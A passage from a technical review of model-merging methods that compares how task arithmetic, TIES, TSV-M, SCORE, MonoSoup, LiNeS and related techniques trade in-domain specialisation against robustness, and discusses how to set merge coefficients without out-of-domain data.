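Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their setup may account for the difference. They used larger models, compressed the base weights to four bits, kept the learning rate constant, and trained low-rank adapters of rank 16, while most of Horoi and colleagues' experiments used rank 8.

Two of these reasons look weak. Horoi and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant for T5, and TIES still got worse. In their experiments, higher ranks reduced the harm from over-training for both averaging and TIES, so rank can't explain why averaging did so badly with Qwen.

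The two studies also define over-training differently. Kozodoi and colleagues define it as starting at the lowest validation loss, but a model's accuracy often keeps improving after its loss starts to rise. Some of their "over-trained" experts may therefore simply have been better experts.

How Kozodoi and colleagues merged the adapters could matter too. An adapter's change to a weight matrix is the product of two smaller matrices. Horoi and colleagues multiply the two before merging, because merging the smaller matrices separately performs poorly. If Kozodoi and colleagues merged them separately, the resulting errors would probably grow as the experts moved apart, which might explain why averaging collapsed. Repeating the Qwen merges with the multiplied matrices would test this without new training.

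### What the stability bound proves

Li, Tang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that too much training harms merging. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) derives an upper limit on the merged model's excess error, which is its expected loss on new data from the trained tasks minus the lowest possible loss on the training data. The limit has two parts. One concerns stability, meaning how much the merged weights would change if someone replaced a single training example. When all experts have the same settings, it is proportional to

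η²K(σ² + 3bζ²) / n

where η is the learning rate, K the number of training steps, n the number of training examples per task and b the batch size. The noise in the gradients is σ², and ζ² is how much the gradients of different tasks differ. The other part concerns optimisation, or how far the merged model is from fitting the training data.

The argument assumes that the loss is smooth, that σ² and ζ² are bounded, and that a small gradient at the merged model means a nearly minimal loss. It also assumes that the experts' coefficients sum to one, which is true for soups but not for task arithmetic with ten experts at λ = 0.4, where they sum to four.

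Li, Tang and colleagues conclude that longer training lowers optimisation error but raises instability, so an intermediate length is best. Their theorems don't quite establish this. The optimisation theorem sets the learning rate η to √(N/K), where N is the number of tasks and K is the training length. This makes η²K equal to N, so the stability part no longer depends on training length, and one term in the optimisation part grows roughly in proportion to K instead of shrinking. The proof of the stability part requires a learning rate proportional to 1/K, which would make instability fall with longer training.

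The experiments are better evidence than the bound, which doesn't include an expert's distance from the base model. In merges of image-classification experts, more training steps helped with some network architectures and hurt with others. Higher learning rates sharply reduced performance, and all merges of one small network collapsed at the highest rate. This is compatible with the distance explanation, since larger steps usually take an expert further from the base model.

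These three studies show how training affects merged accuracy on the experts' own tasks, but none of them tested OOD performance. A training length that is best for those tasks could still be too long for other languages or domains.

### Comparing methods at similar lengths

If distance were the main cause, methods whose updates are equally long should be about equally robust. TSV-M is the clearest problem for this prediction. If its directions are exactly at right angles, the squared length of its update is the sum of the squared singular values it keeps. With ten experts, TSV-M keeps the strongest tenth of each expert's directions. If that tenth holds half of a task vector's squared length, the merged update is √(10 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2 times as long as a single task vector. Even if all directions were equally strong, the merged update would be as long as a single task vector.

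Carvalho and colleagues report that the singular values of their experts' changes fall off sharply, so the largest tenth of them probably accounts for far more than a tenth of the squared length. By these estimates, TSV-M moved at least as far from the base model as TIES, yet it did better on all six tests, and its error on FLEURS was four to six points lower. Anyone with the merged models could replace both estimates with measurements in minutes.

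BoostedTSV-M fits the distance explanation better. It adds up an expert's singular values, largest first, until they reach 30% of the total, then raises every smaller value to match the last one added. This makes the update longer. BoostedTSV-M's in-domain error was 0.14 points lower than TSV-M's, but its error was 2.9 points higher on Brazilian Portuguese and 0.7 to 1.0 points higher on FLEURS. Boosting also changes the update's direction, so the extra length may not be the only cause.

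*MAGIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing methods at equal length. In each layer, it rescales the merged update using the lengths of the experts' task vectors. It then rescales the layer's outputs to match the size of the experts' outputs, using one unlabelled example per task. The table shows in-domain accuracy for merges of eight CLIP experts and of four BERT experts.

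| Method | CLIP, before (%) | CLIP, after (%) | BERT, before (%) | BERT, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 69.1 | 78.9 | 46.5 | 67.9 |
| TIES | 72.4 | 78.1 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| TSV-M | 84.0 | 85.1 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Iso-C | 83.1 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 66.5 |
| Iso-CTS | 81.3 | 85.6 | 51.3 | 63.8 |

Rescaling removed TIES's lead over task arithmetic for both CLIP and BERT. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank by half for CLIP, from 14.9 to 7.5 points, and by three quarters for BERT, from 21.3 to 5.4. So much of the in-domain difference came from scale. With CLIP, though, the three methods based on singular values stayed at least six points ahead of the other two, and that gap must come largely from direction.

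The comparison is inexact because the updates still differ in length. To avoid damage, Li, Zhang and colleagues let updates only shrink in the ten most sensitive layers and only grow in the others. Rescaling layer by layer also changes the direction of the whole update, which a single λ can't do. They tested only the experts' own tasks, so the results don't show how much of the difference in robustness would remain.

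### Distance in weights and change in behaviour

Length is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed, as DARE's lengthened but nearly harmless task vectors showed.

*RL's Razor* (2025) compared possible predictors of forgetting in single fine-tuned models. Three measures of the size of the weight change scored between 0.34 and 0.58, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Some models didn't forget despite large weight changes, and others forgot after small ones. The KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models predicted forgetting much better. It measures how different the two models' output probabilities are, in this case on inputs from the new task. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives its R², the share of the variation in forgetting it accounts for, as 0.96.

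That figure may not carry over to other settings, because it comes largely from artificial tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across several language models and datasets (an R² of about 0.27). Neither study tested merged models. Testing whether KL divergence predicts which merges lose robustness would take little compute, since it only requires running the base and merged models on the same inputs.

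*A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) shows more directly that length isn't enough. It trained merged models further with gradient descent, then split the resulting weight change into a combination of the experts' task vectors, which better coefficients could have produced, and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The full change raised accuracy by up to 20 points, but the combination alone made almost no difference. Methods that only rescale and add whole task vectors therefore could not have produced the best models.

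It also matters which layers stay close to the base model. In *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Tian, Huang and Kira (2024) studied penalties on distance from the base model during ordinary fine-tuning. When applied equally to all layers, a strong penalty kept the model from learning the target data, and a weak one did little for robustness. They got better results on both in-domain and shifted data by pulling layers back towards the base model only where the latest gradient pointed against the changes made so far. *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* applies a similar idea after training by restoring the base model's weights in selected layers of a merged model. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar image tasks while largely preserving it on the experts' own tasks.

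## Which parts of the update carry specialisation and which carry robustness?

TSV-M probably moved Whisper at least as far from its base model as TIES did, yet it preserved far more of Whisper's ability in other languages. Robustness must therefore depend on which changes an update makes as well as how large it is. Proposed explanations involve how much the experts overlap, the balance between strong and weak directions, and the depth of the layers that change. A direction is one component of the singular value decomposition (SVD) of a weight change, and its strength is its singular value.

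Most of these explanations have been tested by editing an update and measuring the effect, which is better evidence than a correlation. But an edit usually changes the update's length too, and many of the tests cover only the experts' own tasks.

### Overlap between experts

Marczak and colleagues introduced the subspace alignment ratio to measure how far two experts change the same outputs of a layer. For experts A and B, it takes the strongest output directions of B's change, as many as are needed to leave out no more than 5% of that change's length. It then keeps only the part of A's change whose output lies along those directions:

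subspace alignment ratio = length of that part of A's change / length of A's whole change

The ratio is 1 if A changes only outputs that B also changes, and 0 if A and B change no outputs in common. But unrelated changes also score above 0. For example, if B's directions span a quarter of a layer's outputs, a random change would score about 0.5.

Chaves and colleagues averaged this ratio over all layers for six CLIP experts trained on the different kinds of image in DomainNet, and for eight trained on separate classification tasks. The DomainNet experts consistently overlapped more, which makes sense because they all learned to tell the same classes apart. Some of the difference could be chance overlap, which is higher for experts whose changes spread over more directions.

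Experts for unrelated tasks overlap too. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) reports an average mean squared cosine of 0.179 between the dominant directions of eight such CLIP experts, about ten times the value for random directions. Every pair was at least seven times above chance.

Chaves and colleagues argue that overlapping directions interfere with each other in the merge and harm performance on unseen domains. A result from Marczak and colleagues points the other way. Across eight image tasks, the merge kept a larger share of an expert's gain when that expert's change aligned more closely with the sum of all the changes (a correlation of 0.88). Experts for digits and traffic signs overlapped with each other and kept most of their gains, while experts for cars and textures overlapped little and kept less.

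The ratio can't settle this disagreement because it ignores signs. It is 1 whether two experts push the same output in the same direction or in opposite directions. Both arguments also rest on comparisons between experts that differ in other ways.

Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging*, came closer to an experiment. From a pool of 14 image experts, they merged eight that relied on different directions and compared the result with merges of randomly chosen experts. Accuracy on three tasks from the pool was 75.7%, against 72.9% for the random merges, but on three outside tasks both scored 47.6%. Overlap seems to have lowered in-domain accuracy here. There was no sign that it lowered robustness, though three outside tasks are not many.

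### SCORE's shared basis

Chaves and colleagues designed SCORE to remove the conflicts they attribute to overlap. For each weight matrix, with D experts, it works as follows:

1. Compute the SVD of each expert's change and keep the strongest 1/D of its directions.
2. Put these directions side by side and orthogonalise them, as TSV-M does. The result is a shared basis, a common set of input and output directions.
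3. Rewrite each expert's whole change as a table in this basis. The entry in row *i* and column *j* shows how strongly the expert sends shared input direction *j* to shared output direction *i*.
4. Keep every diagonal entry. Set an off-diagonal entry to zero if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean of the off-diagonal entries.
5. Add up the experts' tables and convert the total back into a weight change.

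If the off-diagonal entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, SCORE keeps an entry of 0.15 and removes one of 0.5. Trimming in TIES does the opposite, keeping the largest entries.

Chaves and colleagues treat diagonal entries as agreement between domains and off-diagonal entries as conflict. To test this, they varied which entries SCORE keeps. The table gives mean accuracy on the left-out image domains for three sizes of CLIP.

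| Entries kept | Small (%) | Medium (%) | Large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal and trimmed off-diagonal (SCORE) | 65.7 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Diagonal only | 63.6 | 67.4 | 71.5 |
| Off-diagonal only | 58.4 | 62.4 | 67.5 |
| All, untrimmed | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

The off-diagonal entries contain useful information as well as conflict. On their own they scored higher than the small base model, which scored 55.6%, and adding the moderate ones to the diagonal gained about two points. That gain can't come from a shorter update, because adding entries makes the update longer.

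The collapse of the untrimmed version is harder to interpret. For a square matrix, the shared basis is complete or nearly complete, so rewriting a change in that basis loses little or nothing. The untrimmed version should then be the plain sum of the experts' changes, which is task arithmetic at λ = 1. For other matrices, it should be that sum with some parts missing. But task arithmetic at λ = 1 scored 42.5% on the small model in the same benchmark, while the untrimmed version scored 7.6%. Something else must have gone wrong in the untrimmed version, perhaps in the code.

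Even without this discrepancy, the collapse would not prove that the experts' directions conflict, because the plain sum is far too long and trimming its largest entries shortens it. Scaling the untrimmed update down to SCORE's length could separate the effect of length from that of conflict.

### Shared directions that count several times

The two views of overlap could both be right if sharing a direction is useful but adding it once per expert is not. *When Shared Knowledge Hurts* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the strength of each expert's contribution along an output direction with the strength of the merged update along that direction. If three experts each push an output by 1 in the same direction, their sum pushes it by 3, so each contribution appears at three times its proper size.

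Their correction, singular value calibration, averages these ratios over the experts and divides the direction's singular value by the average. In the example, the strength falls from 3 back to 1. The directions stay the same.

When Li, Peng and colleagues applied this to merges of eight small CLIP experts, accuracy on the experts' tasks rose from 68.9% to 81.9% for task arithmetic and from 72.6% to 80.0% for TIES. TSV-M gained only 0.8 points, which is expected if orthogonalising had already prevented most of the over-counting. When they measured overlap on the input side instead, task arithmetic's accuracy fell to 64.9%, so the over-counting seems to matter mainly in a layer's outputs.

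The correction does change the relative sizes of the singular values, but part of the gain probably comes from shortening the update. With 14 experts, uncorrected task arithmetic scored 46.4%, about ten points below the base model, which suggests that its update was much too long. A version of the correction that could only reduce singular values gave consistent gains, while one that could also raise weak ones gave mixed results.

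### Rank collapse

Skorobogat and colleagues describe the same imbalance as rank collapse: as the number of experts grows, a few directions come to dominate the merged update. They measure it with the stable rank:

stable rank = sum of the squared singular values / square of the largest

The stable rank is 20 if 20 directions are equally strong, and close to 1 if one is much stronger than the rest. In one layer of a medium-sized CLIP model, single experts had a stable rank of about 25. Merging 14 experts with task arithmetic or TIES reduced it to below 5.

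The stable rank falls when the strongest direction grows and the weaker ones stay the same, so "collapse" need not mean that the weaker directions disappear. Growth seems to explain at least part of the fall. The largest singular value was about four times as large in a merge of 20 experts as in a merge of four, as would happen if the experts shared directions that added up.

Their remedy, Subspace Boosting, raises the small singular values of the merged update to a common floor. For eight experts on the medium-sized CLIP model, it raised task arithmetic's accuracy from 74.6% to 87.7%. The best setting made every singular value equal to the largest. For weight matrices, this differs from Iso-C only in overall scale, which tuning λ can correct. Li, Peng and colleagues measured 87.5% for Iso-C on the same benchmark.

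The benefit may not carry over to language models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* found that methods that project or level directions generally did not help. The exception was task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting, which improved with more experts but ended up performing about as well as task arithmetic without boosting.

### Raising weak directions in the speech experts

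Carvalho and colleagues built BoostedTSV-M on the same idea, but they boost each expert's singular values before merging, raising any that fall below a floor up to that floor. To set the floor, they add up the singular values from largest to smallest and take the one at which the sum reaches a share β of the total.

Take singular values of 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 20. With β = 0.6, the running total has to reach 12. The first value gives 10 and the first two give 15, so the floor is 5:

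| β | Singular values after boosting | Length of the change | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no boosting) | 10, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 11.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 10, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 12.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 10, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 22.4 | 5.0 |

A smaller β therefore means more boosting. A real layer has many more singular values, so the β = 0.3 that Carvalho and colleagues chose would not normally make them all equal.

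They tried values of β from 0.1 to 1 on the ten Portuguese experts. Lowering β, which increases boosting, reduced in-domain error, with little further gain below about 0.6, but generally raised error on new European Portuguese domains. They think boosting amplifies the domain-specific parts of the update at the expense of shared structure that helps with unseen data.

The sweep varies boosting directly, so it shows that boosting changes the balance between specialisation and transfer. But the effect on new European Portuguese domains is tiny. At β = 0.3, average error was 0.04 points above TSV-M's. BoostedTSV-M was worse on four of the five collections, by 0.02 to 0.12 points, and better on Português Fundamental by 0.15. Losses were larger on Brazilian Portuguese and other languages, but the published sweep covers only European Portuguese.

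The evidence for the proposed reason is weaker. A direction can be weak in one expert and still be common to all ten, so boosting weak directions can boost shared ones as well as domain-specific ones. Boosting also leaves the strong directions at full strength, so shared structure shrinks only relative to the rest. The update's extra length could produce the same pattern by itself. Running TSV-M with λ above 1, so that its update is as long as BoostedTSV-M's, would show how much of the effect is due to length.

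### Levelling that reduced specialisation

Iso-C also makes the singular values more equal, but it didn't specialise as strongly as BoostedTSV-M. Its in-domain error was about two points higher than that of either TSV-M or BoostedTSV-M, and its error on new European Portuguese domains was 19.92%, almost four points higher than TSV-M's.

BoostedTSV-M raises the weak directions and leaves the strong ones unchanged, while Iso-C sets all the singular values to their mean. For singular values of 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1, the mean is 4, so the strongest direction loses more than half of its strength and the update's length falls from 11.7 to 8.9. Iso-C also does this to the sum of the experts' changes, where the strongest directions are likely to be those that all ten share. When the experts all work in European Portuguese, those directions may contain much of what they learned about the language.

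This would explain why Iso-C did well on separate image tasks but badly on ten collections of similar speech. But λ was tuned on validation data in the original Iso-C experiments and not in the speech experiment, where a larger λ might have recovered much of the in-domain accuracy.

Outside European Portuguese, Iso-C had lower errors than TSV-M on Brazilian Portuguese and FLEURS, but a higher error on English (7.83% against 7.24%). Equal singular values alone therefore don't make a merge specialised or robust.

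Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, separate shared from specific directions more directly. They express all the experts' changes in a single set of directions and measure how strongly each expert uses each one. Directions that the experts use about equally count as common, and those that one or a few experts dominate count as unique. They then merge the common part with an ordinary method such as TIES and add the unique parts with a separate coefficient.

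The 10% of directions used most unevenly held 53% of the total strength in a sample layer of a Llama model and 77% in a CLIP layer. This may partly reflect how unevenness was measured, because one of the two scores is naturally higher for strong directions. Treating the two parts separately improved performance on the experts' own tasks for 42 of 44 combinations of model and merging method.

This method could test Carvalho and colleagues' explanation. If unique directions carry specialisation and common ones carry robustness, raising the coefficient on the unique part should lower in-domain error and raise OOD error. Wang, Zou and Li report only in-domain results, so this prediction remains untested.

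### Weak directions in a single fine-tuned model

Merging methods often discard weak directions as noise. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested whether this hurts accuracy by removing weak directions from individual CLIP models. On a set of 20 small classification tasks, keeping only the strongest 5% of directions left average accuracy about the same. In models fine-tuned on ImageNet, removing weak directions clearly lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the five shifted test sets, even when the remaining directions held 95% of the update's squared length.

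Removing the weak directions, which made up 5% of the update's squared length, harmed both specialisation and robustness. The removal shortened the update by only about 2.5%, and a shorter update should, if anything, have done better under shift. This is some of the clearest evidence that an update's content matters apart from its length. But because both were harmed, it doesn't show that strong directions carry specialisation and weak ones carry robustness.

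Discarding parts of an update sometimes looks harmless or even helpful, perhaps because the tasks are small. *CASS* (2026) filtered structured parts out of the task vectors of 12 small image tasks before merging them with task arithmetic. With the small CLIP model, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 71.5% on those tasks and from 57.0% to 58.8% on eight held-out tasks. The filtering probably also shortened the updates.

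Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' own method, MonoSoup, keeps the weak directions and gives them a separate weight. In each layer, it splits the change into a strong part and a weak part. One version puts the boundary where the strong part reaches 80% of the squared length, and the other sets it automatically from how evenly the singular values are spread. The weights are:

weight of the weak part = ρ + (1 − ρ) × c

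weight of the strong part = 1 − weight of the weak part

Here c is the length of the weak part divided by the length of the whole change, and ρ is the square of the largest singular value in the weak part divided by the largest overall. The weak part therefore gets more weight if it is long relative to the whole change or if the singular values fall off slowly.

With singular values of 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the 80% rule, the strong part is 10 and 5. Then ρ is 0.09 and c is 0.28, so the weak part gets a weight of 0.35 and the strong part 0.65. The weights add up to 1, so MonoSoup shrinks both parts, and in this example it shrinks the weak part more. The update ends up at 63% of its original length.

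That makes MonoSoup similar to WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned model with its base and so shrinks the update equally in every direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the two methods on four of the 70 published CLIP copies. They chose the WiSE-FT mixing proportion that gave the best accuracy under shift, and used the 80% rule for MonoSoup. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then mean accuracy on the five shifted sets.

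| Fine-tuned copy | Before editing (%) | WiSE-FT (%) | MonoSoup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 80.4 / 48.0 | 78.7 / 49.1 | 80.0 / 50.0 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 75.0 / 38.6 | 78.0 / 45.8 | 77.8 / 46.5 |
| Best under shift | 78.1 / 50.7 | 78.1 / 51.5 | 78.3 / 51.6 |
| Worst under shift | 76.5 / 36.7 | 77.1 / 45.2 | 78.6 / 44.2 |

Simply shortening the update, as WiSE-FT does, gives most of MonoSoup's gain under shift. For the two weakest copies, WiSE-FT gained 7.1 and 8.5 points, and MonoSoup gained 7.9 and 7.5. For two other CLIP copies, fine-tuned from a different starting point, WiSE-FT gained about 5.8 points and MonoSoup about 6.4.

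The reweighting does seem to help. Averaging the MonoSoup model with the base model in different proportions gave a better curve than WiSE-FT's on all five shifted sets, with results averaged over the 70 copies. Both curves cover a range of lengths, so length alone can't explain the difference. However, the difference is much smaller than the total gain.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested MonoSoup on a small Qwen model fine-tuned on English mathematics, using the same kind of problem in seven other languages. The average score was 30.7% for the base model, 29.1% after fine-tuning and 31.8% after MonoSoup. Each language has only 250 questions, so the differences for single languages are unreliable. The researchers did not run WiSE-FT on this test, so just shortening the update might have done as well.

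### Shallow and deep layers

The layers of an update may matter as much as its directions. Layers near a network's input tend to detect general features, such as edges in an image, while later ones depend more on the task. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, use this to edit a fine-tuned or merged model. They multiply the update in each layer by a factor that rises with depth:

factor for layer ℓ of L = a + b × (ℓ − 1) / (L − 1)

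With 12 layers and a = b = 0.5, the first layer keeps half of its update, the sixth keeps 73% and the last keeps all of it.

They first tried this on eight small CLIP models, each fine-tuned on one image task, and tested every model on its own task and on the other seven.

| Model | Own task (%) | Other seven tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.5 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuned, with LiNeS | 90.3 | 48.0 |

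LiNeS recovered almost all of the lost ability, while the score on the target task fell by only 0.2 points. Wang, Favero and colleagues chose the scaling strength for each model using both the target task and the seven others, so those seven were not entirely unseen.

They also reversed the scaling, shrinking the update in the deep layers instead of the shallow ones. Accuracy on the model's own task fell much further, and accuracy on the other tasks recovered less. This is good causal evidence that, in these models, changes to deep layers carry more of the specialisation and changes to shallow layers cause more of the forgetting. However, the two versions may not have reduced the update's overall size equally, since fine-tuning can change some layers more than others.

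Other comparisons control for length better. Wang, Favero and colleagues combined LiNeS with WiSE-FT on the 70 ImageNet copies and got a better curve than with WiSE-FT alone on all five shifted sets. They also rescaled a plain soup of the copies. The best constant factor raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.99% to 80.17%, while scaling by depth raised it to 80.47%.

Later tests partly support LiNeS. Skorobogat and colleagues merged 20 small CLIP experts and found that adding LiNeS to Subspace Boosting raised accuracy on the experts' tasks from 66.4% to 77.2%. Balancing layers and balancing directions therefore seem to be separate problems. But Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that LiNeS recovered less than WiSE-FT for the copy that was worst under shift, reaching 41.3% compared with 45.2%. Keeping that copy's deep layers at full strength may have preserved some of the damage.

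Measurements inside that copy are consistent with this. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared its internal representations of ImageNet-A images with the base model's. The similarity was about 0.97 in the first layers but only 0.67 in the last. In the copy that performed best under distribution shift, the last-layer similarity was still 0.92. This correlation can't locate the cause, because the last layer's output also reflects changes in all the earlier layers.

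Deep layers also seem to matter in the translation merges, where restoring an expert's last five layers helped more than restoring five earlier ones. It is less clear how to apply LiNeS to Whisper, which has an encoder that processes sound and a decoder that writes text. For T5, which also has an encoder and a decoder, Wang, Favero and colleagues applied the scaling only to the decoder. If that works for speech too, scaling down the TIES merge's update in the early decoder layers might restore some of Whisper's other languages, but it would do little if the damage is in the encoder.

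## Can the balance be set without data from the unseen domain?

The balance can be set only partly without data from the unseen domain. Someone merging models can usually check whether a merge keeps the base model's abilities, because public test sets exist for most of them. They can't check how the merge performs on a new domain if they have no data from it, so they have to rely on default settings, stand-in tasks or the domains they already know.

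### How in-domain tuning picks too large a λ

Researchers usually choose λ, and the share of entries that methods such as TIES keep, by testing a range of values on held-out data from the experts' own tasks. Horoi and colleagues describe this as standard. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) chooses the mix of base and fine-tuned weights in the same way. In-domain data don't measure how well a merge keeps the base model's other abilities, so the search doesn't penalise values that weaken them.

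In the earlier example with two loss curves, in-domain tuning gives λ = 1, where the OOD loss is higher than the base model's. Reducing λ to 0.9 raises the in-domain loss by only 0.008 and lowers the OOD loss by 0.055, because the in-domain curve is flat near its minimum while the OOD curve is still steep. One correction that needs no OOD data is therefore to use the smallest λ whose in-domain score is within, say, half a point of the best.

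Real models show the same bias. *DaWin* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024) mixed the small CLIP model with a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. Tuning the mix on ImageNet validation images gave the fine-tuned copy a share of 0.8, which scored 79.1% on ImageNet and 51.0% on average over the five shifted image sets. Drawing the share at random for each image, from a distribution centred on 0.5, gave scores of 77.5% and 54.1%. Compared with the random choice, tuning gained 1.6 points on ImageNet and lost 3.1 on the shifted sets.

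Choosing which models to merge can have the same effect. In that comparison, a greedy soup, which picks its members by ImageNet accuracy, scored 0.7 points higher on ImageNet than a uniform soup but about 1.3 points lower under distribution shift.

### Settings fixed in advance

The easiest option is to fix the settings before seeing any results. Wortsman and colleagues recommend mixing a base model and one fine-tuned copy in equal shares when nothing is known about the new domain. They found this close to optimal across a range of experiments.

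Equal shares of the base and fine-tuned weights work badly when the base model can't do the task. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP to label tissue images from Camelyon as normal or tumour. The base model was at chance, scoring 50.5% in-domain and 51.6% on the shifted images. Equal shares scored 75.7% and 70.6%, while the fine-tuned model alone reached 99.5% and 94.3%. In-domain validation led to the right choice here because the fine-tuned weights did best on both kinds of data. A quick test of the base model on the target task would also have shown that equal shares were a poor choice.

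Defaults are less reliable with several experts. *To See a World in a Spark of Neuron* (2025) sets λ = 1 for every method based on task vectors when there are no validation data. For task arithmetic, that means adding the full sum of the task vectors, which collapsed on DomainNet. The best λ falls as experts are added, so a default for task arithmetic should scale the average task vector rather than the sum.

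### Settings computed from the weights

Some methods use only the weights to calculate how far to move. Model Stock uses the angles between task vectors, and MonoSoup uses the singular values of one fine-tuned model. TSV-M has a λ, but Crisostomi found that it can be left at its default. MAGIC, a magnitude correction by Li and colleagues, can set the size of the update from the weights alone, and this works well for most merging methods, including TIES and TSV-M. A version of MAGIC that also uses unlabelled examples improves only slightly when given more of them.

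*Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* drops λ. It removes from each expert's change to a weight matrix whatever lies along the other experts' 16 strongest input directions, then adds up what is left. Merging eight medium-sized CLIP experts took about a minute on an ordinary processor. The merged model averaged 89.5% on the experts' tasks, compared with 77.6% for TIES at its best λ. But the number 16 came from a search on those same eight tasks, so the method still depends on task data even though its user needs none. On the language model RoBERTa-large, it did worse than plain task arithmetic.

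These methods also have no information about which test matters to the user. On the Portuguese experts, Model Stock stayed close to the base model and TSV-M moved much further from it, and neither used validation data. Choosing one of these methods therefore also sets a balance between specialisation and robustness.

### Stand-in tasks and held-out domains

A third option is to tune on data that resemble the missing data, as He and colleagues did with the stand-in tasks in MergeBench. For some methods, trying out settings took longer than the merging itself. TIES and DARE took the longest overall because each has two settings to tune.

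A stand-in is only useful if the settings that work best on it also work best on the real task, and often they don't. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) tuned its merges on 400 sampled examples. For one of its models, a mid-range λ was best on one benchmark and a smaller λ on another. *AutoMerge* (2026) used DARE to merge driving models for city and countryside scenarios. Opposite weights worked best for the two kinds of scenario, so no single setting suited both, even though neither kind was new to the experts.

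For new domains, the best stand-in is probably one of the known domains. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) merges seven of eight experts, tests the result on the eighth task, and repeats this for every task. It does so to compare methods, but the same loop can choose λ:

1. Leave out one expert and merge the others at several values of λ.
2. Test each merge on validation data from the domain left out.
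3. Repeat for every domain and pick the λ with the best average.
4. Merge all the experts at that setting, rescaled for the extra expert.

With ten experts and ten values of λ, this takes 100 merges and 100 tests but no training. It assumes that the unseen domain differs from the known ones about as much as they differ from each other. Ten collections of European Portuguese could help to choose a λ for an eleventh, but they can't be used to tell how well the merged model will do on English.

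Even the most similar known domain can be hard to identify. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) adapts models repeatedly as new wildlife photographs arrive. The latest model is not always the best for the next period, because seasons recur and the next photographs may resemble an older batch. To estimate how much a better choice of model could gain, the study picks the one that scores highest on the next period's test photographs. This gives an upper bound, because those test scores aren't available when the choice has to be made.

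Retention is easier to test because the data are available. A developer merging Whisper experts could tune λ on ten of the FLEURS languages and report results on the others. This would probably have exposed the damage in the default TIES merge before anyone used it, though it would not guarantee that the merged model retains its performance on every other language.

### A small labelled sample from outside

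If the developer can collect and label some OOD data, the search can use them directly. Buades and Lisani start with the base model and two copies of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, and search as follows:

1. Average the two copies, which gives three candidates.
2. Move each candidate 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way towards the base model, or the same distances away from it. Keep a move if it raises accuracy on the validation sample.
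3. Average the three improved candidates to make a fourth.
4. Repeat the moves for all four with steps of 1% to 4%, and keep the best model.

The search takes about 60 evaluations and no training. Every model it can reach is the base model plus some amount of each copy's task vector, so the search in effect tunes two numbers.

Buades and Lisani ran the search separately for each of three shifted image sets, using 20% of the set for validation and the rest for testing. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to Model Stock, which merges the same three models without validation data.

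| Validation sample | Sampled set | Mean of the two sets not sampled | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | +3.3 | +2.8 | −3.3 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.4 | +1.6 | −8.4 |
| Sketches | +1.6 | +3.8 | −2.5 |

The gains carried over to shifted sets that the search had not sampled, except that the search on ImageNet-R lost 0.3 points on sketches. When the search used ImageNet images instead, it scored 0.2 points below Model Stock on ImageNet and 1.4 points below it on average over the three shifted sets. The models and the procedure were the same, so the validation data alone changed the balance between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets.

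Tuning only on out-of-domain data is the opposite mistake to in-domain tuning, and it can needlessly lower in-domain accuracy. The searches on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R both reached 71.5% on ImageNet-R, but the first scored 76.4% on ImageNet and the second only 71.3%. The second was five points lower because its objective didn't include ImageNet accuracy. Setting a minimum in-domain score, or maximising an average of both scores, would avoid this.

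It is unclear how much the search adds, because Buades and Lisani did not compare it with a plain sweep between the soup and the base model. Oh and colleagues used one fine-tuned copy from the same published collection and picked the best single λ for each image set. They reached 48.5% on sketches, close to the 48.7% from the search. Choosing λ on the test images slightly inflates their result, but a single well-chosen λ may be enough.

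The samples also contained between 1,500 and about 10,000 labelled images, a fifth of each set. With much less data, tuning a few coefficients is safer than training the merged weights. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* compared the two on the experts' own tasks. With two tasks and very few examples, searching for a coefficient did better because training the weights overfitted, but training did better when there were more examples.

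### A different mix for each input

The methods so far all produce one merged model. DaWin chooses a new mix for each input, using the entropy of each model's predicted probabilities. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads it over many. If H₀ is the base model's entropy on an image and H₁ the fine-tuned model's, then

share of the fine-tuned model = e^(−H₁) / (e^(−H₀) + e^(−H₁))

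If the base model's prediction has high entropy (H₀ = 2) and the fine-tuned model's has fairly low entropy (H₁ = 0.5), the fine-tuned model's share is 0.82. DaWin groups images with similar shares and builds one merged model per group, to avoid building a new one for every image. The ImageNet experiments use two to five groups.

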